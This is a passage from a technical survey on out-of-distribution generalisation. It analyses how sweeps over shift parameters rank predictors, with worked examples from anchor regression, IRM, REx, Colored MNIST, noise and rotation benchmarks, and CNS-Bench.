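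*Anchor regression* includes a published sweep with this structure. A hidden variable H affects both the input and the outcome, with X = t + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, and the shift parameter t moves X. If all the noises have variance 1, a predictor bX has the risk

(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

The causal predictor has b = 1 and a constant risk of 5. Least squares on the paper's training data gives b = 5/3 and a risk of about 3.22 + 0.44t², which is lower than the causal predictor's when |t| < 2. The paper's own method, set to minimise the worst-case risk for |t| up to about 2.24, gives b = 9/7 and a risk of about 4.02 + 0.08t². At the edge of that range its risk is 4.43, compared with 5.44 for least squares. The risk curves for least squares and the paper's method are parabolas centred at t = 0, so two points at different distances from zero determine each one.

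### Nonlinear predictors under noise or rotation

Neither argument works for an image classifier tested on increasingly noisy or rotated images. Noise changes every image rather than the proportions of a mixture, and a classifier's error is not a quadratic function of its inputs.

Accuracy at the two ends of a sweep does not determine how it falls in between. Suppose a classifier separates two classes with a straight boundary and gets every unshifted item right, and the shift pushes each item a distance δ towards the boundary. The classifier gets an item wrong once δ exceeds the item's original distance from the boundary, so accuracy at δ is the share of items that started further away than δ. If every item started at distance 1, accuracy stays at 100% until δ = 1 and then drops to 0. If the distances were spread evenly between 0 and 2, accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% at δ = 0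 to 0% at δ = 2. Tests at only those two points would give the same results in both cases. Because the distances can follow any distribution, accuracy can decline in any pattern, and each additional grid point can reveal something that the others did not.

Random noise smooths the drop in accuracy, but the curve is not a straight line or a parabola. For an item at distance 1 from the boundary, normal noise causes an error about 2% of the time at a standard deviation of 0.5, 16% at 1, and 31% at 2. With a curved boundary, accuracy can also recover as the shift grows. For example, a handwritten 0 or 8 looks odd when turned by 90° but almost normal again at 180°.

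*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) measured abrupt falls in the performance of real classifiers between neighbouring noise levels. The shape of the curve also depends on who or what makes the predictions. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) compared people and image networks as uniform noise increased, using a slope that relates errors to the amount of information transmitted. The slope changed gradually in people and more sharply in standard convolutional networks. The family of environments therefore did not determine the shape on its own, although it does for mixtures.

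Some published curves are not monotone. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, flags every case in which success rises from one severity level to the next. As camera shake increased over three levels, the success rate of a policy called AVA-VLA fell from 63% to 56.5% and then to 27%. With distracting objects, it fell from 67.5% to 66% and then rose to 70.5%. *LIBERO-MOR* treats such reversals as a property of the policy and its environment, not as evidence that the severity levels are in the wrong order. Some reversals may be due to chance. The published rates are multiples of 0.5%, which would fit 200 runs per level, and each rate would then have a standard error of about 3 points.

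A sudden fall in accuracy can also come from how the test is built. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four language models at five levels of severity. Accuracy held up fairly well through level 4 but collapsed at level 5, where o4-mini scored 0.65, down from 0.98 on the unaltered questions, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.41, down from 0.89. But the suite's questions with impossible premises are also at level 5, and every model got almost all of them wrong.

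Since o4-mini got 65% of level 5 right, at most about 35% of its questions can be impossible. The mixture formula then implies that GPT-4o mini scored at most about 63% on the rest, well below its 89% on the unaltered questions. The impossible questions may therefore explain all of o4-mini's drop in accuracy, but not all of GPT-4o mini's.

Continuity cannot replace a known formula, because a continuous family of environments can change direction outside the range examined. Kamath and colleagues studied a related problem, whether a predictor that is invariant at some parameter values must be invariant at all of them. They treated a family as a map from the parameter to distributions, and constructed a continuous one on the interval from 0 to 1 in which complete knowledge of every environment below ¼ is not enough to determine which predictors are invariant across the whole family. If the map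 is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, two environments are almost always enough when inputs and outcomes take finitely many values.

However, that result concerns only invariance, not the whole error curve. Two analytic curves can agree at any finite number of grid points and still differ in between. A fine grid is therefore worth the extra evaluations for a nonlinear predictor under noise or rotation, but not for Colored MNIST.

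### What a family of environments can distinguish

A sweep can distinguish two predictors only if their risks differ somewhere in the family of environments it covers. When each environment is a mixture of the same two distributions, a predictor's risk is linear in the mixing weight, so its risks at the two endpoints determine the whole curve. A predictor with lower risk at both endpoints therefore has lower risk everywhere between them, and the ranking of any two predictors can reverse at most once. For example, two image classifiers with 75% accuracy at both p = 0 and p = 1 have identical curves on Colored MNIST, even if one recognises digits by their overall shape and the other relies on a few pixels and would fail under slight blur. Testing more values of p cannot distinguish them, but a single test on blurred images might.

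Whether an error curve is flat depends on both the predictor and the family of shifts. In *Anchor regression*, the causal predictor has a flat curve when the shift moves the input X. When the shift moves the hidden variable instead, the causal predictor has higher risk than the three alternatives at every shift strength.

The toy model can produce a similar reversal. The same paper shows that adding independent noise of variance s² to every input raises a linear predictor's risk by s² times the sum of its squared weights. The increase is 0.32s² for the pooled predictor 0.4X₁ + 0.4X₂ and s² for the invariant predictor X₁, about three times as much.

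The contrast is even stronger in the original example of Arjovsky and colleagues, which fixes θ at 1 and varies σ², the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y. Their source environments are σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. With equal amounts of data from each, the pooled predictor is X₁/16 + 15X₂/16, and its risk is 0.88 + σ²/256. The invariant predictor, X₁, has risk σ². Between the two environments, the pooled predictor's risk rises only from 0.92 to 0.96, while the invariant predictor's rises from 10 to 20. A sweep over σ² alone would make the pooled predictor look more accurate and more robust. Yet if σ² stayed at 15 and θ fell from 1 to 0, so that the gauge stopped responding to Y, the pooled predictor's risk would rise from 0.94 to 29.1, while that of X₁ would remain at 15.

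## What a few source environments can teach a predictor

The pooled predictor in the running example has a risk of 3.12 at θ = −1, while the predictor X₁ has a risk of 1 there. But a training method would have to choose X₁ using only data from θ = 1 and θ = 2. Whether it can depends on how many source environments there are, where they lie, and what the method assumes about unseen environments.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

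The most cautious assumption is that every new environment will be a mixture of the sources. Risk is linear in the mixing weights, so a predictor's risk in any mixture lies between its lowest and highest source risk. Minimising the largest source risk therefore minimises the worst-case risk over all mixtures. This method is called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), and it protects only against shifts that interpolate between the sources.

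Interpolation can also mean testing at a parameter value between those of the sources. For Colored MNIST the two meanings agree, because an equal mixture of the environments with p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 is the environment with p = 0.15. They differ in the running example, where X₂ has a variance of 3 at θ = 1 and 9 at θ = 2. Its variance is 6 in an equal mixture of those two environments but 5.5 at θ = 1.5.

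The difference is harmless between the sources. A linear predictor's error curve is a parabola that opens upwards, so between θ = 1 and θ = 2 it lies below the straight line through the two source risks, and a bound that holds for all mixtures also holds there. Outside that interval, the parabola lies above the line. For the pooled predictor, extending the line to θ = −1 gives 3 × 0.56 − 2 × 0.24 = 1.20, far below the true risk of 3.12.

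### Extrapolating the source risks

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes a method, REx, that extends such lines on purpose. Its minimax version, MM-REx, minimises

the maximum of Σ λ_e R_e(f), where the weights λ_e sum to 1 and none is below λ_min.

With λ_min = 0 this is group DRO. A negative λ_min allows combinations that lie beyond the sources. The maximum always puts λ_min on every source except the one with the highest risk, so with m sources the objective equals

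(1 − m·λ_min) × (largest source risk) + λ_min × (sum of the source risks).

For the pooled predictor and λ_min = −1, this is 2 × 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.88. A more negative λ_min penalises the gap between the two risks more, and in the limit the source risks must be equal. A simpler version, V-REx, minimises the sum of the source risks plus β times their variance. Setting β = 0 gives pooled training, and a very large β again forces the risks to be equal. The paper found V-REx more stable and more effective than MM-REx.

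Both versions can raise the risk in the easiest source. That tradeoff is reasonable on Colored MNIST, where the extrapolated combinations include real environments. With λ_min = −7, they range from p = −0.6 to p = 0.9, the value used in the published test. Negative values of p are not probabilities, so the method also guards against environments that cannot exist. Since accuracy and risk are linear in p, a predictor with equal risk at two values of p has equal risk at all of them.

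The results fit this account. At p = 0.9, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy and MM-REx 66.1%, compared with 22.3% for group DRO. The REx networks used settings that Arjovsky's team had chosen using the test environment, so their accuracies are probably somewhat inflated.

### Equal risk in two sources

In the running example, equal source risks do not have the same meaning. Take the predictor 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂. Substituting a = b = 0.5 into the risk formula gives a risk of 0.5 at θ = 1 and 0.5 at θ = 2. By the standard of equal risk it looks perfectly stable, and in both sources it beats X₁, whose risk is 1. But its error curve is

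0.375 + 0.5(θ − 1.5)²,

so its risk is 1.5 at θ = 0 and 3.5 at θ = −1. The two sources simply lie at the same height on opposite sides of the parabola.

REx also selects this predictor. No predictor can have a risk below 0.5 at θ = 1, and this one has a risk of 0.5 at both θ = 1 and θ = 2. Group DRO therefore selects it, as does MM-REx for any λ_min ≤ 0. V-REx approaches it as β grows, because it has the lowest risk of all predictors whose source risks are equal. Group DRO selects the same predictor only because of the two slopes used here. The predictor has a lower risk than the pooled one only for θ between about −0.09 and 1.31, so it is worse than pooled training over most of the axis.

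A third source fixes the problem, at least with unlimited data. The risk of aX₁ + bX₂ is quadratic in θ, with 2b² as the coefficient of θ², and a quadratic can take the same value at three points only if it is constant. Equal risk at three distinct slopes therefore requires b = 0, and minimising the remaining risk gives a = 1. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves a general version for linear causal models, in which equal squared error identifies the causal coefficients if the environments include three distinct interventions on each input. Each intervention fixes its input at a constant. With ten inputs, this condition requires thirty interventions.

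With finite data, the third source also has to be far enough from the others. The risk of 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ is 0.375 at a third source with θ = 1.5 and 0.5 at the other two, a difference that is easy to detect. If the three sources had θ = 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, the middle risk would be only 0.005 below the others. With 10,000 samples from each source, the standard error of each risk estimate is also about 0.005, so the curvature would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

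Extra sources of the wrong kind do not help at all. In the original example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the slope stays at 1 and the sources differ in σ², the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y. The risk of aX₁ + bX₂ is then

σ²·[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b².

This is constant in σ² only if a = 0 and b = 1. Requiring equal risk across any number of such sources therefore selects the gauge X₂ alone and discards the invariant input. Like the pooled predictor in that example, X₂ alone does badly if the gauge stops responding to Y. The REx paper acknowledges that the method performs poorly when some environments are inherently noisier than others, because it doesn't distinguish noise from a poor fit.

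### Where invariant risk minimisation fails

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, avoids that trap because it doesn't compare risks. It searches for a representation φ(X), a summary of the inputs, for which the same rule for predicting Y from φ is best in every source. Among the representations that qualify, it picks the one with the lowest total source risk. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the requirement of a shared best rule with a penalty. It multiplies the prediction by a number w and penalises each source in which changing w slightly from 1 would reduce the risk.

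Two sources are not enough for this method either. In the running example, φ = aX₁ + bX₂ qualifies if no multiple of φ predicts Y better than φ itself, which requires

2b²θ² + 2b(a − 1)θ + a² + b² − a = 0

in each source. X₁ satisfies this at every θ, and so does the useless prediction 0. But −0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ also satisfies it at θ = 1 and θ = 2. Its source risks are 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, exactly the total for X₁. IRM therefore has no reason to prefer X₁, although the other predictor has a risk of 6.5 at θ = −1. The same tie occurs for any two distinct slopes whose sum isn't zero. A third slope breaks it, since a quadratic equation has at most two solutions.

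In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many sources IRM needs in a classification model with labels +1 and −1. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the means of d_e "environmental" features change between environments. If the observed inputs are a linear function of these features and data is unlimited, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor from more than d_e sources. If there are d_e sources or fewer and their environmental means are linearly independent, a predictor that uses environmental features meets the IRM condition with strictly lower risk, so IRM selects it instead.

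For example, suppose two environmental features each have variance 1. For items labelled +1, their means are 1 and 3 in one source and 3 and 1 in the other, with the signs reversed for items labelled −1. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has a mean of 4 for +1 items in both sources. The best rule for using the sum is therefore the same in both, and IRM treats the sum as invariant. A third source with means of 1 and 1 would show that it isn't, since the sum's mean there is only 2. Each additional source rules out one such combination, and images may have far more environmental features than anyone has sources.

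The exact number of source environments needed depends on the model; the running example needs three for a single spurious feature. But in both cases, the predictor needs more sources when environments can differ in more ways.

For non-linear predictors, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the number of sources alone no longer guarantees robustness. They constructed a predictor that behaves like the best invariant one near the source data and like one trained on the pooled data everywhere else. In high dimensions, nearly all the source data fall in the region where it matches the invariant predictor, so its IRM penalty is tiny. In a new environment whose feature means are far from those of every source, nearly all the data fall outside that region. If the correlations there are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor gets over 97% of cases wrong, up to a small correction. The guarantee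 holds only if the sources roughly cover the space of possible environments, and then pooled training would probably do well too.

This shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training will find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where each source lies. Their own counterexample does not need this separation and uses the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with a shape bit that disagrees with the label 10% of the time instead of 25%. The colour bit disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one source and 25% in the other, so shape is the better cue in both.

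The table shows half the mean squared error for pooled training, full IRM, and the simplified IRM condition that IRMv1 approximates, assuming unlimited data.

| Colour disagrees with label | Pooled | Full IRM | Simplified IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (source) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 25% (source) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 90% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The simplified method relies on colour more than pooled training does. When shape indicates +1, pooled training predicts 0.94 if colour agrees and 0.45 if it does not, while the simplified method predicts 0.96 and 0.29. Full IRM predicts 0.8 in both cases.

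This happens because the simplified condition checks only one average per source, whereas full IRM requires the mean outcome to match at every value of φ. In this family, the placement of the sources matters much more than their number. The simplified method chooses the same predictor no matter how many sources are added in which colour disagrees less than 28% of the time. It switches to the shape-only predictor only if the average disagreement across the sources is between about 29% and 71%.

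The problem was milder in real networks. In 100 training runs with random settings on the matching image task, IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same test loss, although IRMv1 had clearly been better on standard Colored MNIST.

Even full IRM can choose badly when more than one invariant predictor exists. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments, with a parameter between −1/6 and 1/3, in which two inputs each have a fixed relation to the outcome. The predictor based on the first input has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, and the one based on the second has a loss of 0.47 plus 0.09 times the parameter. If the parameter is negative in all the sources, IRM picks the second predictor, which is worse wherever the parameter is positive. The second predictor's loss varies because the spread of its input changes with the parameter, which changes how much information that input carries.

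### How far apart the sources should be

In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) varied the gap in p between two Colored MNIST sources while keeping their average p at 0.2. A gap of 0.1, for example, means sources at 0.15 and 0.25. They kept the test environment at p = 0.9 and averaged each result over 10 runs. IRMv1 did better than the 50% expected from guessing once the gap reached 0.05. Its accuracy rose as the gap widened and came close to 70.6%, the accuracy of the same network trained on images without the colour cue.

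Because the average is fixed, the pooled data have the same distribution at every gap. The best pooled predictor therefore doesn't depend on the gap, and any benefit from widening the gap must come from how IRMv1 uses the source labels.

Adding sources within a fixed range did not improve accuracy, as expected when the error curves are straight lines. With p running from 0.1 to 0.3, Choe and colleagues measured test accuracies of 70.1% with two sources, 69.6% with three, 68.3% with five and 68.4% with ten. These differences are within about two standard deviations. The total number of training images was also fixed at 50,000, so with ten sources, each had only 5,000 images.

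Another experiment also varied the supposedly invariant relation. The sources had colour probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and their shares of wrong labels differed but averaged 25%. A difference of 5 percentage points did not reduce accuracy, which was 70.4%, compared with 66.2% when the shares were equal. At 10 points, equal to the gap in colour probabilities, accuracy fell to about 50%, and with larger differences it declined towards that of pooled training. IRMv1 apparently relies more on whichever relation varied less between the sources, whether or not that relation will last.

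In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) claim more broadly that a large shift between the sources helps even pooled training. They compared sources at p = 0.1 and 0.2 with sources at p = 0.1 and 0.5. Accuracy at p = 0.9 rose from 28.3% to 49.5% for pooled training, from 28.0% to 49.4% for V-REx, and from 15.2% to 57.4% for IRM.

But one source stayed at 0.1, so widening the gap also raised the average p from 0.15 to 0.30. Colour is a better cue than shape at an average of 0.15, but at 0.30 it is right only 70% of the time, against 75% for shape. An ideal pooled classifier would then follow shape and score 75% in every environment, even if both sources were at 0.30 with no shift between them. Zheng and Teng also moved the second source in small steps, and a statistical test showed that accuracy depended on its position. But the gap and the average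 rise together in that design, so the test cannot separate their effects.

Experiments by Choe and colleagues suggest that the average of the two source values matters a great deal. When they moved the sources from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.35 and 0.45, keeping the gap at 0.1, the accuracy of pooled training rose from about 20% to 62%. The accuracy of IRMv1 rose only from about 68% to 72%.

Zheng and Teng's regression experiment has the same problem. Its sources differ in the noise of a gauge that responds to the outcome. One dataset has three sources with noise variances from 1 to 3, and the other has thirty with variances from 1 to 30. Pooled training came closer to the true model on the larger dataset. But in this setup, least squares gives the gauge a weight of 1/(1 + the average noise variance), which is 0.33 for the smaller dataset and 0.06 for the larger. Thirty identical sources with a variance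 of 15.5 would also give 0.06, so the predictor gives the gauge little weight because it is noisy on average, not because its noise varies between sources.

Still, their claim holds in some families. In the running example, pooled least squares puts a weight of m/(1 + m² + 2v) on X₂, where m is the mean of the source slopes and v is their variance. Slopes of 1 and 2 give a weight of 0.40. Slopes of 0 and 3 have the same mean but a larger variance, so the weight drops to 0.19, and the θ² coefficient of the risk falls from 0.32 to 0.075. The wider spread makes the pooled predictor rely less on the gauge. This can't happen on Colored MNIST, where pooling two sources always produces another environment of the same family.

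### Protection against shifts of limited size

REx and IRM aim at predictors that are stable under very large shifts. *Anchor regression* instead lets the user choose how large a shift to prepare for. It requires a variable A, the anchor, that affects the data from outside, such as a label for the hospital or the experimental batch. The method splits a linear predictor's error into the part that A predicts linearly and the remainder, and it minimises

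(average squared remainder) + γ × (average square of the part predicted by A).

When A is a source label, the predicted part is the mean error in each source. Setting γ = 0 ignores differences between the sources' mean errors, and increasing γ puts more weight on removing them. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares.

The first toy model, in which the gauge has a slope of 1 and an offset c, shows the effect. The sources have c = −1 and c = +1. The best weights on X₁ and X₂ add up to 1, and with weight b on X₂ the objective is

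(1 − b)² + b² + γb².

This equals the predictor's risk in an environment with offset √γ. The minimum is at b = 1/(2 + γ), which gives the following risks.

| γ | Weight on X₂ | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 6.75 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| very large | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

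Each predictor with a finite γ has the lowest risk of any in the table at an offset of c = √γ. With γ = 4, the predictor beats both least squares and X₁ at c = 2, although the offsets in the source environments only reached 1. However, its risk at c = 0 is higher than that of least squares.

*Anchor regression* proves the general result for linear models. Its objective equals the worst-case risk over all shifts in the directions in which A moved the variables during training, at up to √γ times the training strength. The guarantee therefore extends to larger shifts than those in training, but not to shifts in new directions. If a sweep moves along the same direction as the sources, γ determines how far along the axis the guarantee holds.

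The guarantee covers only shifts that add something to a variable, so it does not apply when the slope changes. In the sources with θ = 1 and θ = 2, every variable has mean zero, so the mean error of any linear predictor is also zero. The γ term therefore vanishes, and the method returns the pooled predictor 0.4X₁ + 0.4X₂ for every γ.

Protecting against shifts in one direction can also increase the damage from shifts in another. Suppose that a new environment adds an amount s to the outcome Y itself, which never happened in the sources. In the offset model, this raises the risk by (1 − b)²s². The increase is 0.44s² for least squares, 0.69s² for γ = 4, and s² for X₁. This shift does the most damage to the predictors that best withstand offsets in the gauge, and a sweep over c would not show that damage.

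### Shifts in directions the sources never took

In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) asked how well any method could do against such shifts. In their linear model, each environment adds a shift to the inputs, and hidden factors may affect both inputs and outcome. The source environments include one with no shift. Test shifts can go in directions seen in training, in new directions, or both, but they cannot act directly on the outcome.

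The source data reveal the causal effect of the inputs only along the directions in which the inputs shifted. Along other directions, hidden factors could account for any correlation with the outcome, so many different causal models fit the sources equally well. These models give different worst-case risks for the same predictor, so the source data only partially identify that risk. Kostin and colleagues therefore take the worst case over both the permitted shifts and the causal models that fit the sources.

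Suppose an input shifts by s along a single new direction. Its true effect is unknown but lies between −C and C, and the predictor gives it weight b. The outcome changes by the true effect times s, while the prediction changes by bs. The mismatch is at most (C + |b|)s, which occurs when the true effect has size C and the opposite sign to b. With C = 1 and b = 0.5, the shift adds up to 2.25s² to the risk, compared with at most s² when b = 0. The best predictor therefore gives no weight to inputs along new directions when the shifts are large, but uses them when the shifts are small, because their correlation with the outcome still helps.

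Even the best possible predictor's worst-case risk grows with s² without limit. A rising error curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean the training method was poor if the sweep moves in a direction absent from the sources. Anchor regression and pooled least squares do worse than this optimum once the new shift is large, because both generally keep some weight on the new directions. If the test shifts are entirely new, the worst-case risks of these two methods grow at the same rate, and anchor regression loses its advantage.

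Distributionally robust invariant gradients (DRIG), a later relative of anchor regression that Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb proposed in 2023, also covers only shifts in directions that occurred in training. Anchor regression uses differences in the sources' means to determine which shifts to cover. DRIG also uses differences in the variance of the shifts, so it can learn from sources that differ only in how noisy an input is, and it covers a wider set of shifts.

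Kostin and colleagues tested these methods on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from that of the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined untreated cells with cells in which experimenters had knocked out one of the three input genes. The test data mixed cells with that same gene knocked out and cells with a different input gene knocked out, in varying proportions. For each mixture, they swept the strength of the shift, measured as the test cells' distance from the average untreated cell.

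When all the test cells had the same knockout as in training, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest error. Once some cells had a different knockout, both did worse than ordinary least squares. A predictor designed for the partially identified case did better than all three, and its lead grew with the share of new knockouts. A sweep over strength using only the training knockout would have ranked anchor regression above least squares, and would not have shown that this order reverses when a different gene is knocked out.

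## Choosing the range and spacing of the grid

Changing the range of a sweep can reverse a ranking, just as changing its direction can. In the running example, the pooled predictor 0.4X₁ + 0.4X₂ has a risk of 0.24 + 0.32(θ − 2)², and the invariant predictor X₁ has a risk of 1 at every θ. If θ is uniform on [0, 2], (θ − 2)² averages 4/3, so the pooled predictor's average risk is about 0.67, below that of X₁. Widening the range to [−2, 2] raises the average of (θ − 2)² to 16/3 and the pooled predictor's average risk to about 1.95, almost twice that of X₁.

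| Range of θ | Average risk of the pooled predictor | Share of the range where it beats X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.48 | 100% |
| 0 to 2 | 0.67 | 77% |
| −0.67 to 2 | 1.00 | 58% |
| −1 to 2 | 1.20 | 51% |
| −2 to 2 | 1.95 | 39% |

A sweep from 0.5 to 3.5 would not show that the two curves cross, even though it extends well beyond the sources at θ = 1 and θ = 2. Between −1 and 2, the pooled predictor is better on slightly more than half of the range but worse on average, because its disadvantage at the low end is much larger than its advantage near the sources.

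### Ten levels of noise

Li and colleagues gave early systematic evidence that the range matters just as much for neural networks. They added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits at ten levels, with standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.8 in steps of 0.08, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They trained ERM and more than 20 other algorithms on clean images and level 1, running each algorithm 20 times with different settings. Each test environment contained 10,000 images made from the same originals, so the levels differed only in their noise.

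They picked each algorithm's three most accurate networks at level 4 and tested them at levels 5 and 6 to see how well accuracy at one level predicts accuracy at the next. The table shows some of the average accuracies for a small network and for ResNet-50, a standard network about 70 times larger. Mixup trains on blends of images from different sources, CAD penalises internal representations that can be used to identify an image's source, and spectral decoupling penalises large network outputs.

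| Network and method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ERM | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |

The small ERM networks lost 30 percentage points of accuracy in one step. Chance in the selection of test images explains very little of this drop, since the standard error of an accuracy near 78% is only about 0.4 points with 10,000 images. The paper calls the step a slight increase in noise, which is fair relative to the whole scale, but the standard deviation rose by a quarter, from 0.32 at level 4 to 0.40.

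Comparisons between methods matter more for choosing the range. In a sweep that stopped at level 4, CAD and Mixup would look about equal on the small network, as would ERM and spectral decoupling on ResNet-50. At level 6, the gaps are 11 and 22 points, although the three ERM networks vary widely by then. The results also depend on the architecture. Mixup is far ahead of ERM on the small network but far behind it on ResNet-50.

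Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions suggest a reason for the collapse. ERM networks relied on small local details, which noise destroys early, while CAD networks relied more on the overall shape of the digit. Training on more noise levels narrowed the differences between the best models, but only slowly.

Testing only at the severe end would not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues also trained ERM networks on clean images plus images from one shifted level, and checked whether robustness to a strong shift carried over to milder ones. It did for noise, but not for digits rotated by up to 80°. Training on clean and strongly rotated digits could even reduce accuracy at the smallest rotations, compared with training on clean digits alone. For photographs altered to look as if taken in low light, training on a moderate level helped at all milder levels, but training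 on the most severe level reduced accuracy under mild shifts and even on clean images.

### Pre-trained networks

For some networks, even the first step of this grid was too large. Li and colleagues tested networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or on the image–text pairs used for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They kept these networks fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. On clean digits, the classifiers were as accurate as networks trained from scratch. By level 1, the accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 had dropped over 40 points more than that of its counterpart trained from scratch. Most of the informative part of its curve therefore lies between 0 and 0.08, where the grid has no points.

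Under rotation, the pre-trained networks were slightly worse than the others at small and moderate angles but much better at large ones, so the choice of range would again determine which networks looked more robust. The team suspects that this kind of noise is rare in the pre-training data, whereas rotated objects are common. The networks also differed in more than pre-training, because those trained from scratch could adjust all their weights to the digits. Including level 1 when fitting the linear classifier sometimes made the pre-trained networks much more robust.

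In a further test on photographs of 15 kinds of bird, the ImageNet networks were more robust to noise and low resolution than CLIP, and their lead grew as the images became more degraded. But all 15 are ImageNet categories, so these networks had already learned to tell the birds apart during pre-training.

### Images with adjustable snow

Snow and artistic style are harder to increase in small steps than noise or rotation. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) varies them gradually using a diffusion model, which generates images from text. It adds adapters, small sets of extra weights trained to push the image towards a concept such as "in heavy snow". A scale s multiplies the adapter's weights and serves as the shift parameter. At s = 0 the model produces an ordinary picture, and a larger s adds more snow. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of generation, when the model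 sets the layout, so the same object stays in roughly the same place as the snow increases.

The benchmark covers 14 shifts, eight of style and six of weather, and 100 ImageNet classes. This required 1,400 adapters, one for each combination of shift and class. The scale runs from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, with 32,028 images at each of the six values.

A strong adapter can destroy the object it is supposed to alter, and a classifier that then fails to recognize the object has made no mistake. Dünkel and colleagues therefore filtered the images with four automatic tests. Two compare the image with a text description, and two compare it with the unshifted original. They removed any image that failed at least two tests, together with its versions at the other scales, so every scale has the same number of images. On a hand-labelled set, the filter caught 88% of the images that no longer showed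 their class and wrongly discarded 12% of the others. The released set contains 192,168 of the 420,000 images generated, and people who checked 300 random images from the released set found 3 that did not show their class.

Two of the team's checks help judge where the scale is useful. The team asked people whether the shift was clearly visible, and counted how many images in the snow and cartoon sets still showed their class before filtering.

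| Scale | Shift clearly visible | Class still present |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 92% |
| 2.0 | 76% | 84% |
| 2.5 | 84% | 71% |

At a scale of 1, most images show no obvious shift, so a flat curve up to that point is weak evidence of robustness. At 2.5, almost three in ten unfiltered images no longer show their original class. No scale clearly shifts nearly every image while preserving its class, so the filter is essential at the upper end.

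The team tested more than 40 classifiers. The ranking of five architectures by loss of accuracy was the same at every scale under the cartoon style but changed under the painting style, where a standard vision transformer lost the least accuracy at low scales but did worse than the others at high ones. Some of the smaller changes in rank may be chance, because the team counted two models as different whenever the one-standard-error intervals around their accuracies did not overlap, which is a lenient standard. Rankings also changed with severity when the team lowered the contrast of ordinary photographs, so generated images are not the only cause.

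Accuracy rankings can also change with scale when the results are averaged over all 14 shifts. ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, starts at 93% and a large CLIP model at 87%. They tie at 85% at a scale of 2, and at 2.5 CLIP leads by 82% to 79%. A sweep that ended at 1.5 would show ConvNeXt-B ahead throughout. The filter may contribute to this reversal, because three of its four tests use CLIP and it therefore tends to keep pictures that CLIP still recognises at the highest scales.

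### Setting the endpoints

The variation among the sources is a natural starting point for choosing the grid's range, but a few sources provide little evidence of how far new environments may lie from them. If the m sources and one new environment are independent draws from the same population, the new environment's value is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 values, so it falls outside the sources' range with probability 2/(m + 1). This probability is 67% for two sources, 18% for ten and 5% for 39.

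If we assume the slopes are normally distributed, we can calculate how far to extend the range, but two sources give an interval too wide to be much use. With slopes of 1 and 2, the standard 95% prediction interval for a third slope runs from about −9.5 to 12.5. With only two sources, the choice of test range therefore depends almost entirely on other knowledge.

A probability such as p in Colored MNIST must lie between 0 and 1, so a sweep can cover its whole range. A slope has no such limits, but the gauge's maker may specify a tolerance. If the maker guarantees slopes between 0.8 and 2.2, the pooled predictor performs best at every slope that can occur, and its poor result at θ = −2 is irrelevant. If installers sometimes connect the gauge backwards, negative slopes belong in the test, perhaps as a separate group rather than as the end of a continuous range.

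A comparison may need to cover a wider range than the expected conditions to show where one predictor overtakes another. A predictor that wins up to the limit of the expected range but loses just beyond it is a riskier choice than one whose lead lasts much further. An average over expected conditions can still leave out the extra points.

The range should also stop before the task becomes impossible. Training a reference predictor on data from the test environment can help find that point. If a capable predictor does no better than guessing even then, the inputs probably no longer contain the answer. A good result shows that the environment is solvable, but a bad one may only mean that the reference was too weak. In the running example, the best possible risk at θ = 0 is 1, because the gauge carries no information there. X₁ already achieves this, so a risk of 1 at that point does not indicate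 a poor predictor.

### Puzzles without a solution

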